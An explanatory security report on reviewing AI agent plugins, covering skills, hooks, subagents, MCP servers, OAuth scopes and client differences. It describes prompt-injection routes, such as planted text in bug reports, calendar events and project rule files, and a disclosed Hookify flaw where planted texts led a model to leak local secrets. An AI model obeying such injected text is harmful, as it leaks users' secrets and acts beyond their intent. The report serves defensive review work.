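# Security review of AI plugins that combine instructions, code, tools and account access

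## What an AI plugin contains and what a security review asks

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or calling online services. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is everything in the agent except the model. A client, such as Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, is the application that installs and runs plugins for an agent. An AI plugin is a package that a user installs once to add one or more components to the agent. A component can be written instructions for the model, a program, a connection to an outside service or account, or a command that starts by itself. A single plugin can contain all of these.

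### The parts of a plugin

The invented plugin below helps a software team write release notes, which summarize the changes in a new version. Its layout follows *Package your plugin*, OpenAI's packaging guide for ChatGPT and Codex.

```
release-notes/
├── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── draft-notes/
│       ├── SKILL.md
│       └── scripts/
│           └── collect_changes.py
├── hooks/
│   ├── hooks.json
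│   └── check_setup.py
└── mcp.json
```

The manifest, `plugin.json`, gives the plugin's name and usually its version, author and description. In some formats it also declares the plugin's components. `SKILL.md` contains instructions, in ordinary English, on how the team likes its release notes. While following those instructions, the model runs `collect_changes.py` to list everything the team has changed since the last version. `hooks.json` pairs an event, such as the start of a session, with a command that runs `check_setup.py`. `mcp.json` contains the address of a server through which the agent can read the team's bug tracker and post in the team's chat.

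Other clients put the same things elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*, a Claude Code plugin keeps its manifest in a folder named `.claude-plugin` and its server settings in `.mcp.json`. Many file browsers hide names that begin with a dot, so a reviewer has to list the hidden files too.

The folder `draft-notes` is a skill. It contains a `SKILL.md` file of instructions for the model, often with scripts and reference files. The model uses a skill when a task seems to call for it or when the user names it. A hook is a command that the client runs automatically at a set event, without the model deciding to run it. Some plugins also contain a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions that the main agent can give tasks to. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026), Claude Code users can choose the subagent's model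 and give the subagent access to third-party applications.

An MCP server is a program, on the user's machine or somewhere else, that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. A tool is one operation that the model can call, such as creating a bug report. When a tool works on somebody's account, the user usually signs in and grants scopes, which are named permissions attached to that connection. A scope might allow reading mail without allowing sending it; the example in OpenAI's packaging guide is `docs:read`. (Anthropic's documentation also uses the phrase "install scope" for something unrelated, namely for whom and in which projects a plugin is switched on.)

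A marketplace is a catalogue from which users install plugins or skills. These don't have to be for sale, and a marketplace can list them without anyone having checked them. In Claude Code, a marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, invited anyone with a suitable repository or web address to host their own marketplace.

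A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and processes a program can use. The code interpreter in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) ran the model's Python programs in a sandbox with no internet access. Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. For instance, a stranger could file a bug report containing a sentence addressed to the agent, and the agent would read it while gathering material for the release notes.

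### Trust and reach

A security review has to consider both whether the publisher can be trusted and what the plugin could do if the publisher, the model or an input went wrong. The second depends on the plugin's reach, meaning everything it can read, change, send or start once installed. OpenAI's *Plugins* gives a short description of this kind for a small documentation-search plugin, which needs network access but no credentials and no local server. The release-notes plugin would need a longer description because, outside a sandbox, its hook and its script could open any file the user can open, its server connection could post to the team's chat, and the hook would run again at every session.

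Much of what vendors tell users concerns trust. *Marketplace security*, from the coding client company Cursor, describes a catalogue that draws on "plugin authors we trust" and an internal review of every submission. Anthropic encourages users to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust. It reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not security-audit any MCP server. The advice to rely on trusted sources is reasonable because checking a name is faster than reading a program, but it does not limit what a plugin can do. Anthropic's overview sorts marketplaces into official, community and third-party ones, and a plugin from any of them can run code with the user's privileges.

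A trusted plugin can do harm by mistake, and the mistake may be the model's. OpenAI warned in its 2023 launch post of "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model". Suppose the release-notes skill tells the model to post a draft in the team's channel, but the model picks a channel that customers read. If the chat connection allows posting there, the draft gets out, however reputable the publisher is.

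An attacker can also take over an honest maintainer's account. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), a guide for plugin maintainers, notes that anyone who installs a plugin trusts the developer's entire release process as well as the developer. One malicious change left on the branch that users install from reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Anthropic's community marketplace puts submissions through automated safety screening, according to *Plugins the marketplace* (2026), so Red Hat's claim that there is no centralized vetting goes too far. But screening a plugin at submission doesn't establish whether later changes to it are safe.

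According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, Claude Code by default updates plugins automatically from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not from community or third-party ones. Plugins from the best-known source are therefore also the most likely to change without the user checking them. Turning off automatic updates can delay security fixes, however, because they arrive the same way. If a plugin uses a remote MCP server, whoever controls that server, including an attacker, can change what it returns at any time without changing the plugin files the reviewer read. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* reasonably lists the ability to change the server independently of the plugin as an advantage for developers.

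Trust in a plugin's publisher helps least against hostile text. Red Hat describes a flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel reserved for trusted material. Anyone who could plant a file in a repository could steer the model of any Hookify user who opened that repository. Pluto Security tried five planted texts on Claude Opus 4.6, and all five led the model to leak local secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, reasoning that the user had already accepted the folder as trusted. Where that trust boundary belongs is debatable, but users could weigh the risk only if they knew the plugin's reach, specifically that it carried text from project files into the model's instructions. Hookify's place in the official marketplace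 did not reveal this.

How much of a plugin's behavior a user knowingly agrees to depends on the client. Red Hat describes a chain in which a skill calls a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts a server, although the user has consented only to an install. Codex skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them, and OpenAI notes that MCP servers may need a separate sign-in, but bundled skills are available immediately. Reviewing hooks is most useful when the user can understand them. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 5 million people used Codex every week, and about 20% of users were analysts, marketers, bankers and others who do not develop software.

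Trust in the publisher still matters, because reach alone cannot separate an honest plugin from a malicious one. A backup tool and a data-stealing plugin need the same access to files, and a reviewer who refused everything capable of harm would also refuse most useful plugins. Reach limits how much damage a plugin can do, and the publisher's record helps a reviewer judge how likely that damage is. A publisher who has a second person read every change and who answers reports of flaws is a safer choice than an anonymous account.

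Provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it was built, has a narrower use. Red Hat recommends short-lived publishing credentials to prove who triggered a release, and then SLSA, a framework, and Sigstore, a signing tool, to prove what built it. Sigstore records every signature in a public log. This evidence can show that the package on a user's machine is the one the publisher's build process produced, and that nobody swapped it on the way. A review of reach needs that assurance because its findings hold for one exact version. But if an attacker gets a bad change into the repository and the normal process builds it, the signature will still be valid. A signature on the plugin's files also doesn't cover anything a remote server does afterwards.

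### How the formats developed

The first ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced on 23 March 2023, contained much less than current plugins. A developer built a web service and wrote a manifest describing it, and the model called the service. Expedia, Slack and Zapier were among the twelve companies with plugins at launch. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse information sent to them. Iqbal, in *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins*, judged OpenAI's restrictions on third-party plugins modest and its review process "frail", partly on anecdotal evidence. OpenAI ended new installations and new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing conversations run until 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The Model Context Protocol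 appeared later that year and gave clients a common way to connect to tools. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced the skill format and Claude Code plugins, which added commands that run on the user's machine. Codex adopted the open Agent Skills format that December, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog*.

Codex got plugins in late March 2026, with ready-made connections to services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Codex gets a plugin marketplace for Slack, Notion, Figma, and more*). At launch they worked only in Codex (OpenAI, *Plugin UI changelog*), but ChatGPT and Codex now share one public directory. By July, Barbaste and colleagues had found skills in nine of the eleven coding agents whose source code they studied, and MCP in eight. They also found that Codex used Claude Code's names for hook events word for word. A common package format, Agent Plugins 1.0,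 followed on 6 August 2026. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, credits it to representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Amazon's Kiro as the first compatible clients. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*).

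The common format covers only skills and MCP servers. Hooks and subagents stay in client-specific folders, and Kirschner leaves permissions, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures to clients and others outside the format. The Agent Plugins specification has rules that keep a package's own files inside its folder, but these rules do not sandbox running programs. The same package can therefore have different access in two compatible clients, so a reviewer has to examine the plugin together with the client that will run it.

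### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Several kinds of evidence bear on a plugin's reach without depending on the publisher's reputation. They answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and vendor documentation | What should each component be able to do in a given client? | Whether the client behaves as documented |
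| Analysis of combined access | What could the components do together that none could do alone? | How likely anyone is to bring it about |
| Directory review rules | What does a marketplace check before it lists a plugin? | How well reviewers apply the rules |
| Incidents and disclosed flaws | What has gone wrong already, and by what route? | How often it happens |
| Marketplace surveys | How common are dangerous items in public catalogues? | Whether one particular plugin is dangerous |
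| Scanner tests | What share of malicious items does a tool flag, and what share of harmless ones? | How the tool does on attacks unlike those in the test |
| Runtime tests | What did the plugin do when somebody ran it under observation? | What it would do on another day or with other inputs |
| Permission experiments | How much harm, and how much usefulness, remains after someone narrows the access? | Whether people would keep the limits in daily use |

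Runtime tests can conflict with a plugin's documentation. If the plugin gets past a documented restriction even once, the restriction is unreliable. But a reviewer should still count a documented capability as part of the plugin's reach even if the plugin leaves it unused in a hundred runs, because the capability is still there.

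## What instructions, scripts and hooks can reach

The components that run on the user's machine differ mainly in what starts them. Some run only if the model invokes them, and others run regardless of what the model does. The table follows Anthropic's *Plugins reference* for Claude Code.

| Component | When it loads | Who decides that it runs | Whose permissions it has | What a reviewer must read |
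|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Name and description in every session, full text on use | The model, or the user by name | Those of the agent's tools | The description, all of `SKILL.md` and every file it mentions |
| Bundled script | When it runs | The model, usually because a skill tells it to | Those of the agent's shell | The source code and its dependencies |
| Subagent | Name and description in every session, full text on use | The model, or the user by name | Those of the tools it may use | Its instructions and its header |
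| Hook | With the plugin | The client, at a set event | The user's, with no sandbox | The event, the command and everything the command calls |
| Background monitor | When the session starts, or at the first use of a named skill | The client | The user's, with no sandbox | The command and the source it watches |
| Language server | With the plugin | The client, for files of a given type | The user's | The settings, and the program already on the machine |

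### Instructions without code

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages in which a skill loads. When a session starts, the client puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything from the user. If a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full `SKILL.md`. It then reads the reference files or runs the scripts that `SKILL.md` mentions. The model receives a script's output but not its source code, so it would normally not see a harmful line in `collect_changes.py`.

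The description therefore affects sessions in which nobody drafts release notes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps it in the model's context on every turn unless the model isn't allowed to start the skill on its own. An instruction hidden in the header of `SKILL.md` reaches the model as soon as the user installs the skill, and a reviewer might miss it by taking the header for a label and skimming it. The model also picks skills by their descriptions, so an overly broad one, such as "use for all writing tasks", could bring the release-notes skill into unrelated work.

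A skill that contains no code can still use every tool the agent has. Li and colleagues distinguish the actions available to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and starting programs, from the actions a skill declares in its description and optional header fields. The skill format doesn't require this declaration to be complete, or require clients to limit the skill to what it declares, so the skill can also use any available action that its author never mentioned.

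For the release-notes skill, *D* is listing changes and drafting a summary. *A* includes opening any file the agent's shell can open and posting to the team's chat. Suppose `SKILL.md` told the model to take the version number from a settings file and quote the lines around it. If the file also contained a password, the password could end up in the chat, and a reviewer who checked only the plugin's programs would miss the cause. A model may refuse a harmful instruction, and a client may ask the user before some tool calls, so *A* is an upper limit. The agent's other tools set that limit, so connecting a new tool widens the reach of every skill the user installed earlier.

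An author can try to limit a skill with the header field `allowed-tools`, which lists the tools the skill may use. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field when it authorizes tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. The list can therefore restrict a skill when a reviewer tests it in Claude Code but have no effect when somebody deploys the same skill through the SDK. Unless the reviewer knows that the client enforces the field, it is evidence only of what the author intended.

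A plugin's instructions can also remain after the user removes the plugin. Many agents read files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at startup for standing guidance, and a skill that can write files can add to them. A reviewer dealing with a suspect skill therefore has to check these files as well.

### Scripts and subagents

The model runs `collect_changes.py` through its shell, so the script can do whatever the shell can do and is subject to any sandbox or permission prompt on the shell. The model normally doesn't see the script's source, so the reviewer has to read it.

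When a plugin is on, Claude Code makes every program in the plugin's `bin` folder available to the agent's shell as an ordinary command. The model can use these programs even if no skill refers to them. A reviewer should read each file in the folder and check whether any shares a name with a common command such as `git`. Anthropic doesn't allow this folder in plugins that an organization distributes through its claude.ai settings.

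The model can also delegate work to a plugin's subagents, which can't have their own hooks or MCP servers or set their own permission mode. A subagent file's header can list which tools the subagent may or may not use. If Claude Code can't parse the header of a plugin's subagent file, it ignores every field but still loads the subagent. One badly formed line could therefore remove the restriction `disallowedTools: Write, Edit` and let a subagent meant only to read files change them. Claude Code skips a user's own subagent file if it has the same fault. The command `claude plugin validate` finds such files, so it is worth running even on a plugin that seems to work.

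### What runs regardless of the model

Claude Code's hooks can respond to 33 events, including the start of a session, every prompt the user submits, every tool call and every request for permission to use a tool. A hook that fires before a tool call can block it, so teams can use hooks to enforce their rules. But the model's judgment offers little protection against a harmful hook.

A hook can be a script, a web request, a call to an MCP tool, a prompt to a language model or a subagent with tools. A web-request hook posts the event's data to an address in the hook's settings, so a plugin can send data out without containing a program. Claude Code also passes hook processes every value that the user entered in the plugin's settings, including secrets such as access tokens. `check_setup.py` runs at the start of each session, and a reviewer has to examine every program it starts and every address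 it contacts.

According to Anthropic, some hooks are JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. Anthropic calls a plugin with such hooks a mod. In its guide to plugins in the Claude apps, Anthropic warns that a mod can change what Claude Code does and shows. A user watching the screen for signs of trouble would then be relying on a display that the plugin can alter.

A background monitor is a shell command that runs for a whole session and passes each line of its output to the model. By default, Claude Code starts it with the session, though only in interactive terminal sessions. If the user turns the plugin off, the monitor keeps running until the session ends. One of Anthropic's examples watches an application's error log. Such logs often contain text that outsiders typed into the application, so a monitor with no malicious code can still pass a prompt injection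 to the model. The reviewer therefore has to check both what the command does and who can write to the source it reads.

A language server is a program that analyzes code for an editor or agent, for instance to find where a function is defined. A Claude Code plugin contains only the settings for a language server, and the user has to install the program separately. Claude Code then runs whichever program of that name it finds on the machine. By default, it also gives the model the server's error reports after each edit. A reviewer can't tell from the plugin's files which program will run, so they have to check the machine.

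Red Hat describes installation as giving third-party code full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables, with no sandbox at runtime. This description is fair for hooks and monitors but too broad for plugins as a whole, because Claude Code has optional isolation modes. According to Li and colleagues, these modes didn't exist when the skill format came out.

### Code outside the package

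Under the Agent Plugins specification, every file that a client finds, reads or runs from a package must be inside the plugin's folder after the client follows any links. If `plugin.json` resolves to a location outside the folder, the client must reject the whole plugin. If a `SKILL.md` does, the client skips that skill and loads the rest, as Agent Plugins' *Loading and discovery* explains. The rule keeps a package from presenting a private file on the user's machine as one of its own components.

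Under the rule, a client must refuse to start a server from `../bin/server`, which is outside the folder, but it may start `./bin/server`. The rule is not a sandbox, so it doesn't limit which files that program then opens. The specification also tells clients to treat command arguments and environment values as plain text when they apply the rule, so an argument can name a file elsewhere on the machine without breaking it.

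Claude Code has similar limits on paths, but it allows links to other files in the same marketplace. When it installs a plugin, it copies the contents of those files into the installed version. The plugin's folder in the repository may contain only links, so a reviewer should read the installed copy.

The code a plugin runs may not be in its package. Under Agent Plugins 1.0, the command for a local MCP server can be a path inside the package or a bare name that the operating system looks up among its installed programs. One example in the specification uses the bare name `npx`, a tool that can download a package from the public npm registry and run it. If the plugin doesn't specify an exact version of the npm package, the code can change without any change to the plugin. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in Python scripts that don't specify exact versions of their dependencies.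 A reviewer can't find harmful code that an attacker publishes after the review.

Claude Code limits this risk for a plugin's Node.js dependencies by installing the exact versions listed in the plugin's lockfile and not running the packages' installation scripts. But if the plugin itself comes from npm, Claude Code first fetches it with `npm install` and leaves installation scripts enabled. Code from the plugin can then run before the user starts a session with it, so a reviewer should download and read such a plugin before installing it.

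A plugin can also keep files outside its package. Clients that run local servers must give each plugin a writable data folder and preserve its contents across updates. Anthropic recommends this folder for dependencies that its automatic installation can't handle, and in its example, a hook installs packages there for a server to load later. A new version of a plugin may therefore run code that the old version saved. If the old version was malicious, replacing it with a clean one may not be enough, and the user should also delete the data folder. Claude Code deletes it by default when the user uninstalls the plugin completely.

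Updates can also take effect late. When Claude Code updates a plugin during a session, hooks and servers keep using the old files until the user reloads plugins, and monitors keep using them until the session restarts. A user who has just installed a security fix could therefore still be running the vulnerable code.

### Why the manifest is not an inventory

The model could call only the operations listed in a 2023 ChatGPT plugin's manifest, as Li and colleagues point out. Claude Code's manifest does not set such a limit. According to Anthropic, the file is optional, and without it Claude Code loads whatever it finds in the default folders. A file at `hooks/hooks.json` takes effect even if no manifest mentions it.

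If a plugin's manifest lists its own subagents, Claude Code ignores the default `agents` folder, but if it lists its own hooks file, Claude Code loads both that file and `hooks/hooks.json`. The manifest can also give a web address for an MCP server bundle, in which case part of the plugin isn't in the folder.

Claude Code drops top-level manifest fields that it doesn't recognize and loads the plugin anyway. If an author added a field to declare that the plugin never uses the network, Claude Code would discard it. The validator would warn about the unknown field, but it checks whether the manifest is well formed, not whether the plugin is safe.

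A plugin's marketplace entry can also change what the plugin runs. By default, the entry can add skills, commands and subagents to those in the plugin's own manifest. But if both the entry and the manifest define hooks for the same event, the entry's hooks replace the manifest's. The same plugin folder can therefore run different hooks depending on which marketplace it came from, and a hook that the author included as a safeguard could be removed. The reviewer has to read the marketplace entry together with the plugin.

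Dependencies bring in whole plugins. If the active release-notes plugin depended on another plugin that was off by default, Claude Code would turn that plugin on anyway because an active plugin depends on it. The review has to include that plugin, its dependencies and the range of versions the manifest allows.

Plugins can load without a formal installation. If a folder in the user's personal skills directory contains a plugin manifest, Claude Code loads it as a plugin in the next session. The plugin can include hooks and monitors, so someone who copies what looks like a plain skill into that directory may be adding programs that start by themselves. Claude Code loads plugins from a project's own skills directory only after the user has accepted the trust dialog for that folder, and it never starts their monitors.

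The common format, Agent Plugins 1.0, is easier to check because each package has one manifest, which can't contain components or move them from their fixed places. Hooks and subagents in client-specific folders still need a separate check for each client.

### One package in different clients

GitHub Copilot shows how much depends on the client. It accepts both Agent Plugins 1.0 and its own older format, and a single manifest field, `$schema`, determines which rules it applies. GitHub says that under the new format, Copilot takes hooks, subagents and language servers from a folder called `com.github.copilot`, which other clients ignore. Going by the vendors' documentation, the release-notes plugin from the previous section would fare as follows:

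| Client | The skill | `hooks/hooks.json` | `mcp.json` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Loads | Loads once the user has trusted it | Loads |
| Claude Code | Loads | Loads | Ignored in favor of `.mcp.json` |
| Copilot, Agent Plugins 1.0 | Loads | Ignored | Loads |
| Copilot, older format | Loads | Loads | Ignored in favor of `.mcp.json` |

In Claude Code, the plugin would have a hook but no connection to the bug tracker. In Copilot, adding one field to the manifest would disable the hook and enable the connection.

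What a plugin can reach may also change while the plugin and the client keep the same names. An older version of Anthropic's *Install plugins* said that Claude's chat did not use plugins. Chat now loads their skills, commands and connectors (which link the model to outside services). It still skips subagents and hooks, except in conversations that combine chat with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

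According to Anthropic's current guide, a plugin added to a user's account also downloads to Claude Code when the user next starts a session. A person could therefore add a plugin in a chat window, where its hooks do nothing, and later find them active on their own computer. In September 2026, Anthropic's documentation still excluded sessions that users start in their own terminal from this. Either the client has changed since then or one of the two descriptions is wrong, and the documentation alone doesn't show which.

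### Which risks come from the format itself

Li and colleagues sort the dangers of skills into nineteen scenarios in seven categories: supply chain compromise, consent abuse, prompt injection, code execution, data theft, persistence and spread between agents. They conclude that the most severe threats follow from the design of the skill format, and that incremental fixes alone can't remove them. They blame the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, user approval that persists after being given once, and declarations that no client has to enforce.

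Their classification supports part of this conclusion, because most of the problems that are hardest to fix come from the format's specification. Of the seven scenarios they trace to the specification, six need a change to the specification or have no known remedy. The same is true of three of the six they trace to clients' choices and one of the six they trace to how people distribute skills.

But a problem that is hard to fix isn't necessarily severe, and the paper's taxonomy doesn't include severity ratings. Its seven incidents give the claim little support. Only two involve a scenario that comes from the specification, and researchers staged both. The two large campaigns by real attackers were ClawHavoc, with at least 1,184 malicious skills, and a July 2026 campaign with more than 1.7 million installations. Li and colleagues attribute both entirely to scenarios that come from distribution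 and client choices. The categories do overlap, though. Li and colleagues classify a stolen password as data theft even if the thief could reach it only because one approval covered everything.

The structural claim is strongest for instructions and data. Everything in `SKILL.md` is prose that the model may act on, and no client can reliably tell a planted instruction from an intended one without knowing what the skill is supposed to do. The claim is weaker for approval. Li and colleagues class the trust model as part of the specification, but they cite Claude Code's documentation and a security company's report for it. Agent Plugins 1.0 lets each client decide how to present skills to users and models. Codex already asks users to approve hooks separately, and Li and colleagues suggest that clients could ask again when a skill's content changes, without any change to the specification. They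 also note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API and with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. The client therefore largely determines how much damage a skill can do, even though the format explains why reading the skill can't establish that it is harmless.

### Whether clients behave as documented

Li and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in which Claude Code could run shell commands from a repository's hook settings before it showed the user the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111, but a reviewer who relied on the documented dialog would have understated what hooks could do in earlier versions.

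Even accurate documentation may describe a different version from the one the user has installed. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code accepted values for a plugin's settings from files inside a project, so a repository copied from a stranger could put text into the plugin's hook commands. Newer versions ignore those values. Findings about what a plugin can reach therefore need to include the version numbers of both the client and the plugin.

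Li and colleagues call for conformance requirements on security-relevant fields in skills, and a test suite to check clients against them. The Agent Plugins specification has a conformance checklist, but it covers only that format's rules and leaves hooks to each client. In the meantime, a reviewer can test individual rules, for example by putting a harmless hook in a folder that the client is supposed to ignore and seeing whether it runs.

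## What tool servers, accounts and automatic runs can reach

An MCP server can extend a plugin's reach beyond the user's machine, because the server's tools can act on accounts that belong to the user or the team. The release-notes plugin has one such server, with one tool that reads bug reports and another that posts in the team's chat.

### Local and remote servers

A client starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and usually communicates with it through standard input and output (stdio). Unless a sandbox restricts it, the server has the same privileges as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires any client that offers one-click setup of local servers to show the user the full, exact command and ask for approval before running it. It recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. The user may learn very little from the command, since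 `npx` followed by a package name can start almost any program.

A reviewer can read a local server's code if the plugin contains it or names an exact version. Although a local server runs on the user's machine, it can send data to any address that the machine can reach. Some local servers listen on a network port instead of using stdio. Other programs on the machine may then be able to call them, unless the server requires a token.

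A remote server runs on its operator's machines and receives only what the client sends it, so it can't open the user's files on its own. The reviewer can see its tool list and its answers but not its code. According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, code on the server has no network restrictions beyond those of its hosting environment, so the operator could pass a bug report on to anyone. The package may not include the server's address either. OpenAI's packaging guide explains that a ChatGPT plugin can refer to a server by the ID assigned when someone registered it in ChatGPT. In that case, the reviewer has to look up the connection there.

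The operator of a remote server can change it at any time, but changes to a local package reach users only through an update. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes this update as a chance to check the code again, but adds that few people inspect what changed. The protocol recommends that a server announce changes to its tool list, but only clients that have subscribed receive the announcement. An operator who changes what a tool does but keeps its description has no change to the list to announce. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without a new approval.

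The NSA advises organizations to prefer a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. This is good advice if the server runs in a sandbox, which the NSA also recommends. Without a sandbox, the choice is less clear, because a remote bug-tracker server has access to the bug reports and whatever the model sends with each request, but a local one could read every file the user can open.

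### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the model needs bug report 412 for the release notes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a model gets such data from a server. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. It gives this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result, and the client passes that result to the model.

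| Step | Local server | Remote server | Where hostile text can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the description | The text comes from a program on the machine | The text comes from the operator | In the description itself |
| The client sends the arguments | They go to another process on the machine | They leave the machine | Nowhere new, but text the model read earlier can influence the arguments |
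| The server acts | It has the user's privileges and may contact outside services | It may pass the data to other services | In anything the server fetches, such as a stranger's bug report |
| The model reads the result | The text comes from the process | The text comes from the operator | In the result, including error messages |

The arguments in a tool call can carry more than the tool needs. A search tool expects a few words, but the model writes them and could include anything it has read in the session, such as a line from a private file. For this reason, the specification recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A remote server can also have the client copy an argument into a header of the web request, where proxies and other equipment along the way can read it. The tool's definition marks such arguments with `x-mcp-header`, so a reviewer can check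 that none of them holds a password or personal data.

A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input. In the specification's example, a weather tool requests the user's GitHub username before it returns a forecast. The user might enter information that the model never had, so a reviewer should look for such requests when testing the tools.

A tool result can be dangerous even if it comes from a server that no attacker controls. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) describes a demonstration in which an ordinary calendar server returned a Google Calendar event with hostile text in its description. A server can specify a fixed structure for its results, and the client can check them against it, but a text field can still contain a prompt injection.

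Descriptions are also a poor place for safety rules. OpenAI suggests that developers review them regularly to discourage misuse, and gives the example "Do not use to delete records". The model may follow that instruction, but the tool can still delete records. If the server doesn't need to delete anything, leaving out the delete operation is safer.

A reviewer may see an incomplete tool list, because a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes allow. A reviewer who signs in with read access, for example, might never see the tool that posts messages. The reviewer should list the tools again with the scopes users will have. Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`, and a call meant for one server could then go to the other. The specification recommends that clients tell such tools apart, perhaps with a prefix.

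### Signing in

A remote server that works on somebody's account usually needs proof that the account's owner has agreed. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets a program use an account without learning its password. Authorization is optional in MCP, so some servers don't ask for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps for those that do:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, says where to find its sign-in details and may name the scopes it needs.
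2. The client uses those details to find the authorization server, which handles the sign-in and may belong to a different company.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the user's browser.
4. The user signs in there and approves the request.
5. The browser returns a temporary code to the client. The client exchanges the code, together with a secret it created for this sign-in, for an access token. The secret makes a stolen code useless on its own.
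6. The client attaches the token to every later request. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

Signing in carries some risk because the addresses in step 2 come from the MCP server. A malicious server could direct the client to a private address inside the user's network before anyone has signed in. *Security Best Practices* says that clients running on a company's servers must take this risk into account, and it recommends that clients block private addresses.

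The scopes are harder to determine in advance than a consent page suggests. If the server names no scopes in step 1, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. *Security Best Practices* describes this behavior as one way an attacker ends up with a stolen token that grants too much access. It justifies the rule on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user. This reasoning holds only if the published list is short, as the specification intends. A reviewer can fetch the list and check its length before connecting an account.

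Scopes also accumulate. When a tool needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that covers that scope and all those it requested before, so a connection reviewed with `files:read` may also have `files:write` a month later. OpenAI's packaging format lets a plugin's author list scopes that the client includes in every OAuth request, so the reviewer should check that list too.

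### Two tokens and two identities

The token from these steps is valid only for the MCP server. To read the bug tracker, the release-notes server needs another token from the tracker's own authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the MCP server from passing on the client's token. If the server did, the tracker's records could show the wrong program as the source of a request, and a thief could use one stolen token at several services.

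The separation makes sense, but the scopes a user approves for the MCP server may differ from those the server has at the tracker. The server might request `bugs:read` from the user while its token for the tracker also allows editing. A reviewer has to check both, and the tracker's list of connected applications is a better source for the server's access to the tracker than the plugin's documentation.

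The client keeps one token, and the operator of the MCP server keeps the other. The specification requires both to store their tokens securely, but not in any particular place. Anyone who steals a token can make requests that look legitimate, so the specification recommends short-lived access tokens.

The server may act as the user, as a bot or through an account that the whole team shares. A server that uses OAuth can identify the user from the token. One that requires no sign-in or uses one fixed key for the whole team cannot identify who started a request, and may therefore give everyone the same access. Schneider describes all MCP servers this way, which is too general. With a shared key, a junior employee's agent could read whatever the key's owner can read, and the tracker's log would show the same name for everyone.

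The Model Context Protocol became stateless with its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server can't rely on a continuing session to connect one call with the next. A server that saves a draft can return an identifier, which the model then includes in later calls. Even if the caller has signed in, the server has to check each time that the draft belongs to them. A reviewer can test this by creating a draft with one test account and trying to open it with another.

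### Where plugins keep secrets

Local servers that use stdio don't follow the OAuth steps. Under the protocol's specification, they should take credentials from the environment, meaning the named values a program receives when it starts. Agent Plugins 1.0, the common plugin format, makes this difficult. It forbids secrets in a server's environment settings and in a remote server's fixed headers, because anyone with the package can read them. It also has no field that refers to a credential stored elsewhere, and it leaves sign-in and credential storage to the client.

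A plugin that follows the format also can't rely on finding a token in the user's environment variables. The client may pass these variables to a local server, filter them first or leave them out. If the client passes them all, the server also receives any passwords and keys unrelated to the plugin. A reviewer can test this by setting a variable with a recognizable name and a harmless value, starting a small test server and checking whether the server receives it.

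Clients fill the gap differently. OpenAI's version lets the package name the sign-in method and scopes, but the user or developer enters the secret separately when setting up the connection. OpenAI's guide puts the sign-in method and scopes in an `extensions` field in the server's `mcp.json` entry. Agent Plugins 1.0 doesn't include that field for servers, and under its rules, clients skip any server entry with an unknown field. A client that followed the specification strictly would skip the server in OpenAI's example.

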